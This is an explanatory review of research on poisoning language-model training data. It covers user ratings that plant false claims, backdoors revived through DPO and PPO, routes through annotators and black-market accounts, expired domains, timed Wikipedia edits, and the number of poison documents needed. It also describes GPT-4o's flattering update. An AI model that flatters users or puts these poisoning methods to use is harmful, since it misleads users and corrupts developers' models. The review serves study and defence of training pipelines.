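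The attacker's ratings have more effect when the model's answers are random. Suppose the model has two possible answers and gives the false one with probability p. The attacker sees the false answer in a share p of attempts, and each thumbs-up pushes the model toward that answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p, since an answer that is already certain can't become more likely. The average effect per attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and less than 0.01 when p is 1 percent. GPT-5, a leading commercial model when OpenAI released it in 2025, also split its answers fairly evenly when the researchers gave it such prompts.

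The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, trained with KTO on 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned. Some of the poisoned examples concerned an invented African animal called a wag. The model picked the false claim in 5 percent of multiple-choice questions before training, and afterward in 51 percent in one test and 65 percent in another. When the researchers put false answers directly into the training data instead of getting the model to generate them, the figure was 97 percent.

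Multiple-choice questions overstate the attack's effect on most users, who ask open-ended questions. Even with 5,000 poison examples in a set of 10,000, only 16 percent of the model's open-ended answers about invented facts contained the planted claim. Inserting false answers directly had reached 93 percent on open-ended questions with 200 poison examples. The attack is therefore much less effective when the attacker has to work through prompts and ratings.

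The attack worked better with code. The researchers rewarded programs that connect to a website without checking its security certificate, which leaves the connection open to interception. After training, 60 percent of the model's solutions contained the flaw. This is probably the most worrying result in the paper, because the flaw is a single setting in a program that otherwise works, and users may run the program without reading it.

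Hillel and colleagues say the attack also works with DPO, but the effects were far smaller, at 11 and 5 percent. The experiments cover one flaw in code, two invented creatures and four false news stories, and the researchers put the ratings into a dataset themselves. The results show that ratings can change a small model's factual claims as well as its tone, but not that a user could do this to a commercial chatbot, whose developer may filter the ratings or not train on them.

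### Poison at two stages

Preference training on clean data can stop a backdoor planted during instruction tuning from working. Sanderson and colleagues planted one in Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 by replacing 90 refusals in the instruction data with harmful answers. The trigger then worked on over 90 percent of harmful requests. After DPO or PPO on clean data, the success rate was near zero in every model.

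That looks like good news for developers, but the researchers found that poison in the preference data could bring the backdoor back. For DPO, they report these success rates on Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model:

| Poisoning rate in instruction tuning | Poisoning rate in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

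Sanderson and colleagues treat poisoning 0.5 percent in instruction tuning plus 1 percent in DPO as the same budget as 1.5 percent in DPO alone. The split attack needs fewer poisoned examples, because the 0.5 percent is a share of the refusals alone. It takes about 22 instruction examples and, if they used the full Anthropic dataset, about 425 comparisons, whereas poisoning 1.5 percent of the comparisons would take about 640. Still, most of the effect comes from the DPO poison, which succeeds even without poisoned instruction data.

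These rates are well below the 4 to 5 percent that Pathmanathan and colleagues needed when they poisoned examples at random. This may be partly because Sanderson and colleagues adjusted all of the model's parameters during DPO, while Pathmanathan and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters.

PPO provides clearer evidence that clean training had only suppressed the backdoor. Poisoning 5 percent of the preference data had almost no effect when the instruction data was clean. Together with 2 percent poison in instruction tuning, it revived the backdoor in the larger models. Qwen3 1.7B resisted even when 10 percent of the preference data was poison. (The paper also labels a grid of successful PPO attacks as results from Qwen3 1.7B. This contradicts its text, so the label is probably a mistake.)

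The researchers did not test reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, which needs no preference labels, but *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes backdoors planted through that method's training data.

The PPO result seems to conflict with that of Rando and Tramèr, who got a backdoor from the same 5 percent poisoning rate. Their main runs, however, also included the poison in instruction tuning. They say they did this for simplicity and that the attack also works when the instruction data is clean. If Sanderson and colleagues' result also applies to Rando and Tramèr's setup, 5 percent is the threshold for an attacker who can poison both stages, and someone who only ranks answers would need more. The two studies used different models and PPO settings, so a direct test would have to repeat Rando and Tramèr's runs with clean instruction data.

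The two studies also reached different results on instruction tuning alone. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning 5 or 10 percent of the data did not create a backdoor that carried over to new prompts and topics, while Sanderson and colleagues needed only 90 examples to create a backdoor. The quality of the poisoned examples may explain the difference. Sanderson and colleagues replaced refusals with detailed harmful answers and tested on requests from the same collection. Rando and Tramèr used the worse of two existing chatbot answers, which is often not very bad. For example, in one pair from the Anthropic dataset, about why people refuse a vaccine, both answers are harmless, so swapping them teaches a model almost nothing about obeying harmful requests.

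An attacker who wants to use both stages has to get the same trigger into both datasets. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors worked on both, so they would have been well placed to do this. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated two attackers with different triggers, the later attacker's trigger dominated under DPO. Under PPO, the instruction-tuning trigger had no measurable effect and the later trigger had very little. If the developer ran clean DPO between instruction tuning and PPO, poisoned PPO data could no longer revive the original backdoor, but a backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO.

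## Who can reach the data: contributors, annotators, users and the open web

In the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison into the dataset themselves. He, Xing and colleagues object in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) that most studies assume an attacker could do the same, and few explain how. Developers keep much of their training data private, supervise the people who write and rank answers, and clean the results before training. The danger therefore depends on who can contribute to real training data and what checks they face.

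### Users' ratings

A mistake by OpenAI provides the best evidence that ratings can change a commercial model. On April 25, 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update had introduced an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

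During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. The company's early assessment was that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings may have been only part of the cause.

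GPT-4o's users were rating answers honestly, not attacking the model, and many of them liked being agreed with. An attacker who submitted a few hundred ratings would have to compete with all the other users. Hillel and colleagues needed only 200 ratings, but these made up 10 percent of their training set. They suggest that a larger dataset may offer little protection, because other researchers have found that the number of poison examples matters more than their share of the data. But that finding comes from pretraining and instruction tuning, and may not hold for ratings.

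The rollback also shows how much a developer's tests can miss. OpenAI's automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. The company had no test for flattery, and it released the model even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. A planted falsehood about a single company would affect far fewer conversations, so tests like these would be even less likely to reveal it.

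*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said the company was changing how it collects and uses feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI still describes the ratings as often useful. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how many ratings it used or whether it limits how many one person can contribute, and an attacker's chances depend on both. Anthropic, too, says it may train on chats that users submit through its thumbs buttons.

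### Annotators and volunteers

Paid annotation is now a large industry. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors and that several were fired for having AI do their work. Agencies manage more than 10,000 of these contractors and audit them for such AI use, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026).

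*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese-language feature, follows "Katya", a writer who found work through Mercor, a data company whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. An AI interviewer asked her about her résumé over a webcam. The job offer required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She then joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and the company canceled the project within days.

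An attacker in Katya's position would control both the question and the answer, but would not know which model they were poisoning. That might suit an advertiser who wants a brand mentioned in any chatbot, but not someone targeting a particular company's model. At three hours a task, it would also take more than seven weeks of full-time work to write 100 examples, the number Wan and colleagues used.

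Other data companies appear to have had much weaker checks. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes an *Inc.* investigation into Scale AI's work for Google in 2023 and 2024. *Inc.* reported that contractors on a program meant for experts submitted gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT. A former manager said there were no background checks, and some workers the company caught came back by using software that hides a computer's location. Scale AI disputes the story and says it removed spam before any data reached customers.

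Even a company that checks identities may not know who is doing the work. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's annotation platform. The sellers recruit people in Europe or North America to pass the identity check, then route their own internet traffic through a home connection in the recruit's country. One seller claimed to get ten accounts a day ready for work. Fraud is also common in this market, and the reporters paid $100 for an account they never received.

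Outlier says every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. One man who managed a team of workers in Kenya complained that the platform had blocked 40 of his accounts. An attacker with 40 working accounts would need only about 53 dishonest labels from each to match the roughly 2,100 in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, and perhaps none of the accounts would look unusual. A developer who found the poison could trace it to the accounts, but perhaps not to the attacker. The attacker would still need to get all the accounts onto the same project.

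Leaks could help with that. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes project documents that Scale AI left in public Google Docs. One project for xAI used 700 prompts to improve a chatbot's conversation. The files also labelled individual contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", so Scale AI was at least tracking who did bad work.

Everyone in these stories wanted money, and poor work is different from sabotage. Gibberish from hundreds of careless workers lowers a dataset's quality, but it doesn't push the model toward any particular behavior. A poisoner has to pair the same trigger or subject with the same response repeatedly. They would also want to do good work on everything else, so the checks that catch spammers might well miss them. None of these reports identifies a worker who deliberately planted a behavior in a model, but that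 is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the companies and reporters were looking for cheating rather than sabotage.

A volunteer can contribute to an open instruction dataset without being hired, or can publish a new one and hope that developers use it. Anyone can inspect an open dataset, so outsiders may find the poison. But inspection may not help much against attacks such as the one by Chaudhari and colleagues, who left every question and final answer unchanged.

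### Getting poison into web datasets

Anyone can publish a web page, but the attacker needs it to end up in a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two reliable ways to do this. One exploits image datasets that consist only of captions and web addresses, leaving each developer to download the pictures. When a domain name expires, whoever buys it decides what the old addresses return. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million images.

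The researchers bought some of the domains, served no poisoned data from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. In a simulation, 1,000 poisoned images were enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60 percent of the time.

Their other attack matters more for language models, which often train on Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when the software copied it. The software copies articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker can predict when it will reach each one:

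predicted time ≈ start of this snapshot + (time it copied the article last time − start of the last snapshot)

Most predictions of when the software would copy an article were accurate to within about 30 minutes. To allow for this and other uncertainty, an attacker could edit the article about an hour before it was copied. About 32 percent of the edits that volunteers undo last longer than that. Carlini and colleagues estimate that at least 6.5 percent of well-timed malicious edits would get into a snapshot of the English Wikipedia. The median estimate for other languages was 8.2 percent. They made no edits to test this, and they expect that Wikipedia would block anyone who tried it on a large scale.

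Developers have fixed some of these problems. Six of the ten image datasets in the original study now include a hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file does, and the most popular download tool can check it. The check also rejects images that have been changed harmlessly, such as by resizing. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three large datasets released after the study first appeared had no hashes.

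For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that it could include volunteers' corrections. The second measure would raise the share of malicious edits that volunteers catch in time from 50 to 90 percent. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper doesn't report that Wikipedia adopted either measure. Neither would work for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with and no moderators.

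Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks by searching two datasets for domains whose owner and images had both changed. The only match was a domain whose new owner was showing advertisements.

### How many documents does it take?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker's influence depends mostly on the number of poison examples, rather than their share of the data. If it depended on their share, poisoning the web would be far harder than poisoning an instruction dataset.

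Researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each poison document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poison documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

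Souly and colleagues then tested instruction tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and the number of poison examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data. Using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, they also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poison examples were enough for a success rate above 80 percent, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. This formula fitted the German results:

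success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poison examples. According to the formula, an attacker facing a dataset 100 times as large needs only about five more poison examples to reach the same success rate. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the data too. The number needed also depended on the training settings, rising from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate.

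These results remove most of the advantage that instruction data seemed to have. An attacker may need a few times as many web documents as instruction examples, but not hundreds of thousands of times as many. Applying the results to larger datasets still requires some extrapolation, because the largest model in the study trained on 260 billion tokens. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would make up a share about 40 times smaller than any the researchers tested.

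Poison from the web also has to survive every later stage of training. Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model during pretraining, then trained the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers as a stand-in for safety training. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. They also cite earlier work in which backdoors that produce gibberish survived later training, while jailbreak backdoors mostly did not. Poisoning web data may therefore work better for attackers who want to disrupt a model than for those who want its help with crimes.

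### Which route is easiest?

| Data | Poison examples in the experiment | Attacker's goal | Likely screening | What a developer could trace | Later training to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction examples | 100 (Wan and colleagues); 520 (AutoPoison's lowest rate) | Treating a phrase as positive; brand mentions | Reviewers and filters | A worker's or volunteer's account | Preference training |
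| Preference labels | About 2,100 (Rando and Tramèr) | Obeying harmful requests | Reviewers and comparison with other annotators | A worker's account | Any further rounds |
| User ratings | 200 (Hillel and colleagues) | A false claim | Automatic filters, if any | A user's account | Any further rounds |
| Web documents | 250 (Souly and colleagues) | Gibberish | Automatic filters | A web address | All later stages |

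The counts in the table do not rank the routes by difficulty, because the goals and models differ. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is probably much easier than teaching it to obey harmful requests on any subject, the goal with the highest count. AutoPoison's 520 is the lowest count tested and may not be the minimum needed.

The number of poisoned examples is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. An annotator who ranks nine answers to a prompt produces 36 comparisons, so fewer than 60 rankings would yield 2,100 labels, although so few prompts would probably produce a narrower backdoor. Wikipedia is harder to poison than it looks, because if 6.5 percent of malicious edits get into a snapshot, placing 250 of them would take about 3,800 attempts, and volunteers would surely notice. An attacker would do better to publish ordinary web pages and wait for a crawler to collect them.

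Outsiders may have easier access to a model through the later stages of training, for three reasons. An attack may need only a hundred good instruction examples. The attacker chooses every word of them, and is paid to write them if working as an annotator. Less training follows that could remove the effect, although clean preference training did suppress the instruction-tuning backdoor of Sanderson and colleagues.

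He and colleagues argue the opposite, and they are right that these channels are narrower. Anyone can publish on the web without permission, while an annotator has to be hired, get assigned to a suitable project and satisfy reviewers, usually without knowing who the client is. But the spam at Scale AI and the market in Outlier accounts suggest that supervision can be much looser than He and colleagues assume. Souly and colleagues note that adversaries might infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but call the practical feasibility of this "less well studied" than that of poisoning the web.

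For now, the web looks easier for an attacker to reach than instruction data, but instruction data looks more useful once reached. Preference data is harder to use because the annotator doesn't write the answers. Ratings are the easiest data to submit but give the attacker the least control, and developers disclose little about how they filter ratings.

### Training with fewer human labels

Developers are also relying less on human preferences. A computer can test whether a program written by the model works, or check the model's answer to a mathematics problem against the correct one, and reward the model accordingly. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this leaves no preference labels to poison, as long as the developer controls the computers that generate and score the answers. An attacker could still tamper with the problems, as in *Backdoors in RLVR*.

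Most work has no such test. No program can check whether an advertisement is good, so AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write detailed grading criteria, according to 科技迷M. A dishonest contractor who writes a bad criterion could affect the score of every answer that a developer grades with it, rather than the one comparison that a false preference label affects. But a reviewer can read a criterion and ask why it is there, which is much harder to do with a preference label.

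A language model can also compare the answers, following written instructions about which to prefer. This removes the annotator from each decision, but the developer then has to trust the model, which itself learned from web pages and other outsiders' data. Some annotators already use AI without the developers' consent. The contractors whom OpenAI's agencies fired had been passing off AI's work as their own.
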